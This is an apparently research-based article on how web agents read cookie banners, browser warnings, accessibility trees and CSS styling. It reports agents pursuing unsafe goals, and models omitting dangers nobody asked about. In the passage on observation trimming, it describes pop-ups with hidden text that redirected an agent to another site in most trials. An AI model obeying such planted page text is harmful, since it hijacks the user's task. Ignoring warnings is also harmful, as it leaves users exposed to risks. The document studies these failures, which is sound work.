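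Labels like this are a familiar problem for blind people. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) used a screen reader to examine cookie notices on 1,058 websites. The screen reader could read 95% of the notices, but only 42% had descriptive button labels.

An agent that searches by keyword can fail on wording that helps people. A search for "reject" would miss "Only necessary cookies", the label that did best at getting people to decline. With Congiu and colleagues' negated labels, the same search would find "Don't reject non-necessary", which is the accept button. A model that reads both negated labels has enough information to choose correctly, but it has no colour to fall back on if it misinterprets them. A model that received only the tree would not receive the colour change that moved people's choices by 35 points.

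Extra clicks remain an obstacle for an agent, as with the hidden-reject banner. In a follow-up with 188 people, Congiu and colleagues replaced the reject button with one labelled "Manage cookies". Only 3% rejected non-necessary cookies, whether or not that button was the prominent one. Developers can program software to take the extra steps. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) reports that BannerClick, a program that answers cookie banners automatically, rejected cookies on 263 of 351 sites where it detected a banner. On 39 of those sites, it went through the settings screen, which its developers had programmed it to try when it found no reject button.

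In Clarke and Mehrnezhad's survey, 17% of the sites with a notice offered a direct way to reject cookies but made it visually less prominent, and 33% offered no direct way at all. Reading the page as text could help with the first group, but the second is about twice as large.

### Whether an agent would overlook the link

Participants in Berens and colleagues' study often missed the link because they hadn't read the paragraph around it. A model that receives the second tree has the whole paragraph in its input, and the banner is only a few lines long. The model would therefore probably identify the link in most cases, but it may not click it. In experiments, agents often accept cookies even when the alternative is obvious.

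Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, asked eight agents to find the lowest price for shoes on a test site. Its cookie banner had one button to accept all cookies and another to deny them, so both choices were equally easy. Four of the agents accepted in at least one version of the test. Three of them, ChatGPT Agent, Claude Computer Use and Browser Use running in Chrome, accepted only when they had to answer the banner to get the page's contents. Claude for Chrome and Director, another commercial agent, rejected cookies in the same situation.

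Some acceptances came from a browser extension, not from a decision by the model. When Browser Use ran in Chromium instead of Chrome, it accepted cookies every time because it came with an extension that removes banners by accepting them.

*Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about choice. The researchers ran Browser Use with six language models on mock sites where a cookie banner blocked the page. On the standard banner, the agents accepted in 92.0% of the trials in which they answered it. When the researchers told them to deny all cookies, the figure fell to 5.2%. The banner was the same in both cases, so most of the agents could find the decline option when they had a reason to use it. Without that instruction, they were probably finishing their task the quickest way, much like the people who accepted for convenience.

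The instruction to deny all cookies was less effective when the banner had no decline button, and agents accepted in 46.7% of trials. A text link falls between a button and no button, since the decline option is present but less obvious. None of Saito and colleagues' nine designs included such a link.

Their results also don't show how agents that receive only text would behave. Highlighting the decline button cut acceptance from 92.0% to 61.8% when the agents had no privacy instruction. Colour alone could not have had this effect if the models had received only roles and labels, so some information about the button's appearance probably reached them, perhaps through a screenshot or a descriptive name in the code.

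Evidence about links themselves comes from research on advertising. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, asked agents to take out subscriptions on a copy of an Austrian news site. The site had banner adverts at the sides, each an image inside a link. Agents running on Browser Use never clicked these adverts, even when the image included the words "Order Now". When the researchers placed a real HTML button over the adverts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked an advert in 7 of 10 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 5.

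Missing text is a better explanation for this than a preference for buttons over links. In another test, Nitu and colleagues removed the added button and put a description of the advert in the page's code, positioned off the screen. The agents then clicked the adverts in 9 or 10 of every 10 runs, depending on the model. The adverts were still links, but now they had text that a program could read. A decline link normally has such text already, so these results give little reason to expect an agent to ignore it just because its role is `link`.

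The same study gives more reason to worry about extra steps. Its cookie banners had an "Accept All" button and put "Deny All" on a second screen. In 90 runs across three banner designs, no agent opened that screen. The agents were asked to summarise an article and had no instructions about privacy. These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore further.

None of these experiments tested a decline link with an agent that received only text, so the prediction that such an agent would identify the link remains an inference. Researchers could test it by giving a model the two trees above many times, with and without an instruction to refuse cookies, and asking it in separate runs to list every way of refusing. If the model listed the link but clicked "Accept" when it had a task to finish, it would have identified the link but not used it. If the list omitted the link, the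 model would have failed to identify it, even though the text included it.

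## A browser warning that worked through design and not wording

The faint links and extra clicks that make cookies harder to refuse can also protect people. In 2014 Google redesigned the page Chrome shows when it can't confirm that a connection is secure. The new version had a bright blue button for leaving the site and put the option to continue behind an extra click. In a field experiment, this design raised the share of people who left from 32.1% to 58.3%, with the same explanatory text. An agent that reads the page as text would still encounter the words and the extra click but wouldn't see the button's color, which matters only if agents, like people, need help to notice a warning.

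### What the warning is for

When someone opens a site over HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, the browser encrypts the traffic so that nobody on the network can read or alter it. It also checks the site's certificate, a digital proof of identity, because an attacker on the network could otherwise pose as the site. Both protections use a technology called SSL, or TLS in its newer versions. If the encryption is too weak or the check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows a warning.

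Some of these warnings signal real attacks. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions Syrians who saw them when the country's telecoms ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. Others are false alarms, which can come from a badly configured server or the login screen of a public Wi-Fi network. The browser usually can't tell the two apart, so it leaves the decision to the user.

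Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's old certificate warnings, compared with 33.0% of Firefox's. Felt and colleagues set out to design a warning that people would understand or, failing that, one that would at least get more people to leave the site.

### Four versions of the warning

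The old text described a certificate from an issuer the computer's operating system did not trust, and ended by advising people not to proceed. The new text is titled "Your connection is not private" and has a single sentence, which says that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords.

The old design gave the safe and unsafe choices equal visual emphasis. The new one uses what Felt and colleagues call opinionated design, visual cues that promote the choice the designer recommends. The safe choice is a bright blue button, the style other Google products use for their main action. The only other option is a link labelled "Advanced". People who click it see the unsafe choice, a dark grey text link, and a technical explanation of the error.

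Between 24 June and 24 July 2014, Chrome assigned four versions at random to a small fraction of the people using its pre-release editions.

| Text | Design | Warnings | Left the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text had an advantage of only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could easily be chance. Felt and colleagues add that the new text's longer label made the unsafe button slightly larger, which may have cancelled out a small benefit from the wording. The new design then added 26.2 points, far more than chance could explain. The yellow background did 5 points worse than the grey one, which surprised the researchers.

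Google released the grey version in Chrome 37 in August 2014. The share of ordinary users who left the site rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the gain.

Better understanding doesn't explain it either. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues showed the text of each warning and asked what might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% with the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so even the higher figure is about what guessing would produce.

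### The warning as text

Suppose that an agent received these pages in Playwright's snapshot format. The labels for leaving and continuing are made up here, and the paragraph is cut short. The new text in the old design would look roughly like this:

```
- heading "Your connection is not private" [level=1] [ref=e2]
- paragraph [ref=e3]: Attackers might be trying to steal your information …
- button "Continue to example.com" [ref=e4]
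- button "Leave this site" [ref=e5]
```

The same text in the new design would produce this tree:

```
- heading "Your connection is not private" [level=1] [ref=e2]
- paragraph [ref=e3]: Attackers might be trying to steal your information …
- link "Advanced" [ref=e4]
- button "Leave this site" [ref=e5]
```

If the agent clicked "Advanced", the next snapshot would have two more lines:

```
- paragraph [ref=e6]: (technical explanation of the error)
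- link "Continue to example.com" [ref=e7]
```

The trees omit the blue and grey, but the first two still differ. The option to continue is a button in the first tree and is absent from the second until the agent clicks "Advanced", assuming the page hides it with something like `display:none`. As with the greyed cookie banner, changing only the colour does not change the tree, so the 5-point gap between the grey and yellow backgrounds would not arise for an agent reading it.

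The redesign also removed the instruction "You should not proceed", because Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the recommendation from the design, even without reading. A text-reading agent has to infer the recommendation from the mention of attackers and the lack of an obvious way to continue. The version that worked best on people could therefore work less well on such an agent than the old one, although none of these studies tested that.

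Some agents would not receive the warning page. The browser, not the website, generates it, so a tool that requests raw HTML without a browser would normally report only a failed connection. Browser-automation tools can also return an error message instead of the warning.

### How much the extra click explains

The new design changed the colours, the layout and the number of clicks at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the 26 points. Earlier research suggests that the extra click accounts for the smaller part, though that research probably underestimates the click's effect.

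For *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. To continue, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" and then click a button that appeared. Of those who made the first click, 98% made the second. Firefox's own warning had a third step, a pop-up with more technical information, and about 85% of the people who reached it went on to the site.

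These results imply that an extra step deters between 2% and 15% of the people who reach it. With the new text in the old design, 67.9% of people continued to the site. Deterring 2% of them would account for 1.4 percentage points of the later gain, and deterring 15% for about 10. By this estimate, at least 16 points came from something else, such as the blue button.

However, the 98% covers only people who had already made the first click, so it leaves out anyone who didn't realise that "I Understand the Risks" led to a way of continuing. Farronato and colleagues did count such people in their cookie experiment, where moving the reject button to a second screen cut rejections by about three quarters. People may be more determined to reach a website than to refuse its cookies, so the effect in Chrome was probably smaller, but it could still have been well above 10 points.

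The evidence on colour is no clearer. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues also restyled their copy of the Firefox warning with Google's colours and buttons, and 55.8% of people clicked through it, compared with 56.1% for the copy without that styling. But they were testing whether a corporate look would make people less cautious, and did not try to make the safe choice more attractive, which was the purpose of the blue button.

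The extra click might help an agent judge whether the warning is a false alarm, because it brings up the technical explanation. People rarely want that information. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's old certificate warnings.

### The same techniques in warnings and dark patterns

The Chrome warning's bright button, faint link and extra step would count as interface interference and obstruction on a cookie banner. A broad definition of dark patterns would cover the warning too, unless the definition also depends on whose interests the choice serves.

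Felt and colleagues wanted to convince people, not trick them, and they worried that some would miss the "Advanced" link and believe they could not continue. They monitored Chrome's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the way through. This is weak evidence, since someone who doesn't know that an option exists has little reason to complain about not finding it. The researchers suggest that other designers consider leaving the unsafe option visible.

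The browser warning differs from a dark pattern mainly in its stakes. Someone who obeys a false alarm loses access to a harmless page, while someone who ignores a real one may lose a password. But colour alone doesn't show whether a blue button is meant to protect users or manipulate them, so a developer who adds colour to an agent's input, or removes it, adds or removes both kinds of pressure together.

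### The argument that agents need no alarm

Visual alarms compensate for how little people read. Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds on half of the old certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of people who ignored a warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the site decided within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than the others, which fits the idea that repetition wears down their attention.

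Unlike a person who skims, a language model processes every word in its input, whatever colour the word is on the screen. If it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, it also can't grow used to a warning through repetition. On this argument, colour helps people who don't read the text, so an agent that reads everything loses nothing without it.

Chrome's warning is an easy case for the argument because it fills the page, its tree has only a few lines, and it blocks the task until the agent responds. Many warnings, such as a note on a booking page that the airline won't refund the fare, block nothing and share the page with hundreds of other elements.

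### Warnings on long or shortened pages

Models generally become less reliable as their input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All but one were less accurate on the longer documents.

The position of a sentence can also affect accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in which one sentence held the evidence for the answer. All three were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, though even there Jev answered correctly 80.4% of the time.

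This weakness doesn't appear in every test. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no drop in accuracy for facts in the middle of the input when each question specified which fact to find, even when the input filled 97.5% of the space available to Claude, Anthropic's model. The difficulty of the task matters as well as the length of the input. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. A current model could probably find a refund warning on a long page if someone asked it to.

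The model can't find a warning that the software around it has already removed. Pages in WorkArena, a set of office tasks for testing agents, contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML, according to *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*. Some developers cut long pages off at a fixed length. The research agent in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), for example, reads at most 20,000 characters of a page.

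Other programs try to keep only what is relevant. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller model to read the accessibility tree and select the lines that mattered for the user's goal. When instructed to keep lines if in doubt, the smaller model removed 51% of the tree, and the agent completed 51.5% of the WorkArena tasks. When instructed to discard irrelevant lines without hesitation, it removed 71%, and the agent completed 49.7%. The difference in completed tasks is well within the margin of error, so the scores do not show whether the extra cuts removed any warnings.

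*Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* uses a measure with the same limitation to compare trimming methods. It finds the smallest set of page elements whose removal made an agent fail, which contained fewer than two elements on average, and checks how often each method kept the whole set. Deleting a warning about refunds would not stop an agent from booking a flight, so a method could get a perfect score and still delete that warning every time.

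A security experiment by Kerboua and colleagues gives a more direct reason for concern. It tested pop-ups whose hidden text tried to send the agent to another website. An agent based on GPT-4.1, prompted to beware of attacks, obeyed the pop-up in 73.4% of trials when it received the full tree. Trimming the tree cut this to 1.0%, because the smaller model that did the trimming removed the pop-up's text. But the agent then completed only 2% of its tasks, since the pop-up still blocked the page and the agent had no information about it. An honest pop-up warning also interrupts the task and has little connection to the user's goal, so the same trimming might well remove it.

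### Warnings outside the task

In the tests of long inputs, a question pointed the model to the relevant information. But an agent's user rarely asks about warnings, and models often leave out important information that nobody asked for.

For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When told to report all significant findings, the models almost always included the dangerous one. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o included the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The descriptions were the same under both instructions, so the models were able to identify the danger.

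The results varied widely among three larger models. With instructions that focused on the nodule, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 83%. GPT-5 never reported it, although its result for the work-up instruction rests on only nine cases. Shin suggests that developers may differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers. If so, reading text does not inevitably cause the omissions, and newer models could do better.

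A web agent that leaves a warning out of its report may still have taken it into account. But agents also fail to act on information plainly in their input. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added a command to a test environment and documented that it would return the complete solution to the agent's task. Agents received this documentation in more than 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, a reason that wouldn't apply to heeding a warning. On two other sets of tasks, giving one model more time to reason made it much more likely to use a solution it had found.

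*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine leading models as computer-use agents and found that they often pursued a goal even when it was unsafe or impossible. Prompts that encouraged them to reflect helped only a little.

A warning that reads like ordinary text is probably the easiest to miss. *MGAL* (2026) found that models often choose sentences by the words they share with the surrounding text and neglect each sentence's role in its paragraph. The sentence "Fares on this page are final" contains no word such as "warning" or "danger", and someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon hasn't mentioned refunds. A red box might mark the sentence as important on the screen, but a model that reads only the text has to infer its importance from the meaning.

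Plain text can carry some emphasis. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models give more weight internally to the relevant words of a passage when those words are in capitals. Capitalizing them raised accuracy by up to 8.95 percentage points in models that answer directly. It had almost no effect on the two text models tested that reason in writing before they answer, so capitals may do little for agents built on reasoning models. Page code can also mark a warning as important, which is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice to label elements for its browser.

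Having a second model check the first may work better than making the text more prominent. Shin gave another model each scan description and the first model's report on it, and told it to flag any critical finding missing from the report. The second model caught the omission in all 24 cases where the first had left out the danger. In 24 similar cases with no such danger, it raised three false alarms. A web agent could use a second model in the same way before it pays for something or submits a form, though this would require an extra model call. The second model would need the untrimmed page, because it can't flag a warning that another program has already deleted.

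## An experiment with page code that includes style information

A web page's code specifies how its buttons look, so an agent that receives enough of that code can work out their appearance without an image. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues at the technology company NEC compared agents that received accessibility trees with agents that received HTML including layout information from CSS in *Read More, Think More*. GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of a set of office tasks with the HTML and 55.8% with the trees, but most weaker models did worse with the HTML. The experiment did not test whether the styling influenced the agents' choices.

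### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from the benchmark introduced in *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024). It runs on ServiceNow, software that large companies use for IT support and other internal services. An agent might have to filter a list by up to five conditions, fill in a form, order an item from a catalogue or read a number off a chart. Enomoto and colleagues used ten variations of each of 33 task types, 330 tasks in all, and counted any attempt that needed more than 15 steps as a failure.

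Every element on a page had an identifier, and the model acted by writing a command that included one, such as `fill('12', 'hello')`. Playwright carried out the command in a real browser. For GPT-5.1, the trees averaged 6,720 tokens per step and the HTML 56,653, more than eight times as many. Models that accept images also did the tasks with a tree and a screenshot, which together averaged 7,446 tokens.

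### Which models gained from the HTML

The table shows the share of tasks that some of the models completed. Effort and budget are settings that control how much a model reasons before it acts. A dash marks a model that can't take images.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
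| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Enomoto and colleagues tested open models in nine settings, and in seven of them the models did worse with HTML. The largest drop was 18.8 points, for gpt-oss-20b. Given the longer HTML input, this model named elements that weren't on the page much more often. GPT-5.1 rarely did this, and Gemini avoided the problem when it had the large reasoning budget. More reasoning also increased the benefit of HTML, which was 8.8 points for GPT-5.1 at low effort and 17.5 at high effort. Stronger models have come out since, and if this pattern holds, they should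 be able to use the longer input too.

Part of the gain came from the page format. The trees used indentation to show which elements belonged together, while the HTML used tags. When GPT-5.1 received the tree in tags as well, it completed 60.0% of the tasks, so the format accounts for about 4 of the 17.5 points. For Gemini with the large budget, the gain shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7 when both versions used indentation, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 330 tasks.

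### Blocked clicks and stacking order

The HTML also reduced a type of error that depends on layout. A click fails if another element covers the target. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to click the "Google Search" button while a menu of suggested searches covers it. Playwright returns an error message, which the agent receives with its next copy of the page. The agent can then try something else, but it has used up a step.

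An accessibility tree for such a page might contain these lines:

```
- listbox "Suggestions" [ref=e5]:
  - option "flights to lisbon" [ref=e6]
- button "Google Search" [ref=e7]
```

They list the menu and the button one after the other, with no sign that the menu covers the button. HTML with styling could include that information. In this made-up example, both elements measure their position from the same point:

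```html
<ul style="position: absolute; top: 40px; height: 200px; z-index: 10">…</ul>
<button style="position: absolute; top: 90px">Google Search</button>
```

Elements with a higher `z-index` value appear in front of those with a lower one. The menu stretches from 40 to 240 pixels down the page and the button starts at 90, so if they also overlap horizontally, the menu covers the button. A model that works this out can close the menu first.

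Blocked clicks became less common with HTML for every model in the error analysis, especially the stronger ones. The HTML included `z-index` values, and Enomoto and colleagues hypothesize that the stronger models used them to avoid covered elements, but they didn't run the same tasks with the styling removed. A `z-index` value only determines which element is in front if two overlap, so a model would still need to know or guess their positions.

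### Other explanations for the gain

The results with screenshots suggest that appearance explains only part of the benefit. A screenshot shows every colour and size and which menu covers which button, but adding one to the tree raised GPT-5.1's score at high effort by only 3.9 points and Claude's by 1.2. Perhaps these models were worse at getting information from images than from code, but HTML also contains much that is unrelated to appearance.

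Most of the gains came from a few types of task. Of Claude's 14.6-point gain, 11.8 points came from filtering lists, where it completed about 39 more of the 60 tasks. Its score on the 90 catalogue tasks didn't change. To filter a list, the agent has to open a hidden menu, add the right number of conditions and fill each one in. HTML may have helped simply because it has more detail about the menu and its fields.

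In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, the same four researchers examined 59 steps from WorkArena tasks and calculated how often removing one kind of information from the page would take away something the agent needed to succeed. Removing the text would do so in 30.5% of the steps, compared with 22.0% for the `value` attribute, which can hold the contents of a form field, 16.9% for `id` and 10.2% for `class`.

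The `style` attribute, which holds CSS written directly on an element, was not among the five most important attributes. The fifth, `onclick`, affected 3.4% of the steps, or two of the 59, so `style` can't have affected more than that. However, the researchers considered only information that the agents reported using, so the analysis would have missed any styling that an agent relied on but didn't report.

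The figure for `class` is harder to interpret, because an agent may need a class name for something other than working out a colour. Class names connect elements to rules in a stylesheet, but scripts also use them to find elements, and developers use them to mark states such as "selected".

### Class names and colours in the code

Some class names do describe appearance. Bootstrap, a free collection of ready-made styles for websites, has one for each kind of button. A cookie banner built with it might include these lines:

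```html
<button class="btn btn-primary">Accept</button>
<button class="btn btn-link">Decline</button>
```

According to a copy of Bootstrap 3's documentation in Debian's archives, the class `btn-primary` gives a button "extra visual weight" and marks the main action in a group. The class `btn-link` plays down a button by making it look like a link, though it still works as a button. A model that has learned these conventions could infer that people see the first as a solid button and the second as a few words of linked text.

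Honest visual signals can also reach an agent through class names. Bootstrap uses `btn-warning` for actions that call for caution and `btn-danger` for dangerous or potentially negative ones. If a "Delete account" button is red because of its `btn-danger` class, an agent that receives the HTML gets the class even though it doesn't see the red. Bootstrap warns developers that colour alone conveys nothing to people who use screen readers, and advises them to make the meaning clear in the visible text or add hidden text for screen readers. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would normally receive that hidden text too.

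But a class name is only evidence of what the designer probably intended. A developer can restyle `btn-primary` in pale grey, or name the class `x7` and make the button bright blue. The second choice would remove the agent's clue without changing what human visitors see.

Inline colours are more reliable because they give the actual value:

```html
<button style="color: #999999; background-color: #ffffff">Decline</button>
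```

An agent that fetches this HTML without a browser still gets both colours. But many sites keep their colours in separate CSS files, which the agent would also have to fetch and interpret. In *Hierarchical Multimodal Pre-training for Visually Rich Webpage Understanding*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) thought that interpreting CSS, normally a browser's job, was too complex for the models of the time to learn. The number of files is also a problem, since displaying a single page requires fetching more than 50 additional web addresses on average, according to Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) in *ClueWeb22*.

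A developer can avoid this problem by letting a browser load the page and then asking it for the computed styles, the final values for each element after the browser has applied every rule. The developer could add them to a snapshot like this:

```
- button "Accept" [ref=e4] [color=#ffffff] [background=#0b57d0]
- button "Decline" [ref=e5] [color=#9a9a9a] [background=#eeeeee]
```

These additions would add only a few tokens per button, far fewer than the full HTML. The method also works on a large scale. Overwijk and colleagues built a collection of web pages for research on search engines and language models, and used a browser to record 30 visual features of each element, including its position, size, font weight, and the red, green and blue values of its text. The collection has this information for two billion pages.

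Computed styles still need some interpretation. If a button has a transparent background, its background value doesn't give the colour people see behind the label, so the program has to look at the elements underneath. If the background is a photograph, it has no single colour.

### Calculating contrast

A code such as `#9a9a9a` doesn't directly indicate whether text is hard to see, but a program can calculate that from the colours of the text and its background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set a minimum contrast between the two. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, it is 4.5 to 1 for normal text and 3 to 1 for large text, which means at least 18 points, or 14 points in bold. The formula is:

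```
contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)
```

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Relative luminance measures brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the contrast ranges from 1 to 1 for identical colours to 21 to 1 for black on white.

W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* explains how to get the luminance from a colour code. Take the grey `#999999` on a white background. The three pairs of digits are the amounts of red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each pair is the hexadecimal number 99, which is 153 in ordinary decimal notation. The first step is to divide by 255:

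```
153 / 255 = 0.6
```

The next step corrects for the way screens encode brightness. For values above 0.04045, the calculation is:

```
((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.3185
```

The luminance is a weighted sum of the three results, with weights of 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue. The weights add up to 1, and the three results are the same for a grey, so the luminance is also 0.3185. White has a luminance of 1, which gives:

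```
(1 + 0.05) / (0.3185 + 0.05) ≈ 2.85
```

The contrast is about 2.85 to 1, well below the minimum of 4.5 to 1 for normal text and slightly below the minimum for large text. The same method gives about 6.4 to 1 for the white label on the blue Accept button in the example above, and 2.4 to 1 for the grey label on the Decline button.

None of this requires a picture of the page. W3C tells people who check contrast to take the colours from the browser or the page's code, not from the text on the screen, because browsers smooth the edges of letters. This smoothing can make thin type look much fainter than the colour set in the code.

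The rule exempts disabled buttons, which are often faint for a good reason. To find misleading buttons, a program could look for ones whose labels fall below the minimum contrast but which the code doesn't mark as disabled. People may wrongly assume that such a button doesn't work, as with TuneUp's grey option. The low contrast could be a trick or just careless design, but either way the agent would have a reason to check that option before choosing another.

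### Why contrast is not the same as prominence

The contrast formula measures how easily people can read text, which is only one part of what makes an element stand out. It largely ignores hue so that the result is useful for people with different kinds of colour vision. Pure red text and medium grey text (`#7f7f7f`) both have a contrast of about 4.0 to 1 on white, so a program that reported only contrast would give a red warning and grey small print the same score.

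Contrast ratio can also rank two buttons in the wrong order. If the Decline label were black text on a plain white background, its contrast would be 21 to 1, compared with 6.4 to 1 for Accept, but the solid blue Accept button would probably still attract more attention.

Comparing each button's background with the page around it works better here. The blue Accept button has a contrast of 6.4 to 1 with the white page, while the white Decline button has a contrast of 1 to 1, so its background is invisible. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast (Level AA)* sets a minimum of 3 to 1 for visual information that people need to identify a control. But this comparison would still miss the effect of other elements, such as a dozen more blue buttons. To estimate salience, a program would need to combine colour with size, position and the appearance of everything nearby.

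### Software that uses styling and then discards it

Many agents would not receive the colours at all, because the software around the model removes them. *WEBSERV* (2025) describes a system that uses CSS to find and remove invisible elements, then keeps only approved HTML attributes, such as `id` and `name`. Ishmam and Marino's HTML sample marks elements as visible but contains no colours.

The test software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) offers another solution to blocked clicks by removing elements from the text if they are hidden, off the screen or covered by something else. If a menu covers the search button, the software leaves the button out, so the model can't try to click it and doesn't have to work out the stacking order.

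Developers who care only about completed tasks have good reason to discard colour. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* describes an automated search that wrote a program to shorten WorkArena pages to about a fifth of their length. The search rewarded programs for staying within that limit and keeping the information agents needed to succeed. The winning program removes stylesheets and the `class` and `style` attributes, but keeps `disabled`, `checked` and `selected`. An agent using it retained 84% of its original success rate and took 30.2 seconds per step instead of 65.7.

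The missing class names may explain some of the lost 16%, but the program removed too much else for the result to confirm this. Either way, an agent that used this program on a shopping site would receive no colours or class names.

### Knowing that a button is bright and being drawn to it

A bright button can attract a person's eye before they read its label. A model receives `background=#0b57d0` as a few more characters of text, with no visual emphasis. It might correctly report that Accept is more prominent than Decline and still click Decline.

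Styling could influence a model's choices in a different way, though. On a page without dark patterns, the button with the class `btn-primary` usually saves the form or goes to the next step. A model that has learned this from many pages may prefer such buttons, even on a cookie banner where the class marks whichever option the site's owner wants visitors to choose. An agent that receives style information could then be easier to steer than one that receives only the tree. A capable model might instead treat a large difference in contrast as a sign of manipulation and examine the fainter option more carefully.

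WorkArena can't show whether an agent would choose the brighter of two buttons when its instructions left the choice open. The benchmark's instructions spell out everything the agent needs to know, so the agent rarely has to decide what its user would prefer. The tasks use ordinary office software, and a high score means that the agent did things like filter the right list or order the right laptop.

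To measure that, researchers could give an agent the snapshot above, which includes colours, then repeat the test with the two buttons' colours swapped but their order and wording unchanged. If the agent accepted cookies less often after the swap, the colours would have influenced it. Asking the model which button stands out would test only its knowledge. Saito and colleagues ran a similar test in which they highlighted the decline button on a cookie banner, but their agents may have seen the highlighting in an image.

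## Tests of agents on deceptive and altered pages

Swapping the colours of two buttons can show whether colour influences a particular agent. Testing whether agents are safer with text than with screenshots also requires giving the same model the same task and page in both forms. Several teams have tested agents on deceptive or altered pages since 2025, though none of the studies discussed here makes both comparisons. Their results suggest that bright colours and large elements influence agents that receive screenshots, but that confusing wording, preselected options and false messages mislead agents more often. A text version of the page preserves all three of these.

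### What a fair test needs

A complete test of a bright "Accept" button has four parts. The researchers run one model on a page with a bright button and on a page with a plain one, and supply each page both as a screenshot and as an accessibility tree. The results might look like this, with made-up figures for how often the agent accepts cookies:

| Input | Plain button | Bright button |
|---|---|---|
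| Screenshot | 50% | 70% |
| Accessibility tree | 65% | 65% |

In the full table, the bright colour raised acceptance by 20 points with screenshots and had no effect with the tree. Testing only the page with the bright button would hide this difference, because the acceptance rates there were similar, at 70% and 65%. The agent that reads the tree accepts often for some other reason, such as the order of the buttons.

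As with the greyed cookie banner, changing only the colour doesn't change the tree, so the bottom row is mainly a check that the colour isn't reaching the model another way, such as through a class name. The size of the effect with screenshots is much harder to predict.

The test also needs an agent that can do the task. An agent that gets stuck before it reaches the cookie banner can't accept cookies, so a researcher who only counts acceptances would record it as resisting the trick. The user's instructions also have to leave both options open, because if they rule one out, a capable agent will choose the other whatever its colour.

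### Changing only the appearance

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, tested how appearance affects four agents that receive screenshots. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, and changed the CSS of one item on each page but not the HTML. The 48 variants included coloured backgrounds, different fonts, blurring, and larger or smaller cards (the boxes that hold an item's picture and text). The agents scrolled through the page and clicked an item. The researchers ran each variant 50 times and compared the altered item's share of clicks with its share on the original page.

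Changing the item's background colour raised its share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. OpenAI's agent, for example, clicked the item in 36.4% of runs on the original pages and 49.6% when the item had an orange background. Larger cards also got more clicks, but part of that increase may have been accidental, because any click inside the card's borders counted and a larger card is easier to hit. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect overall, but the five most effective changes for UI-TARS, a small open model, were all to the typeface or text size.

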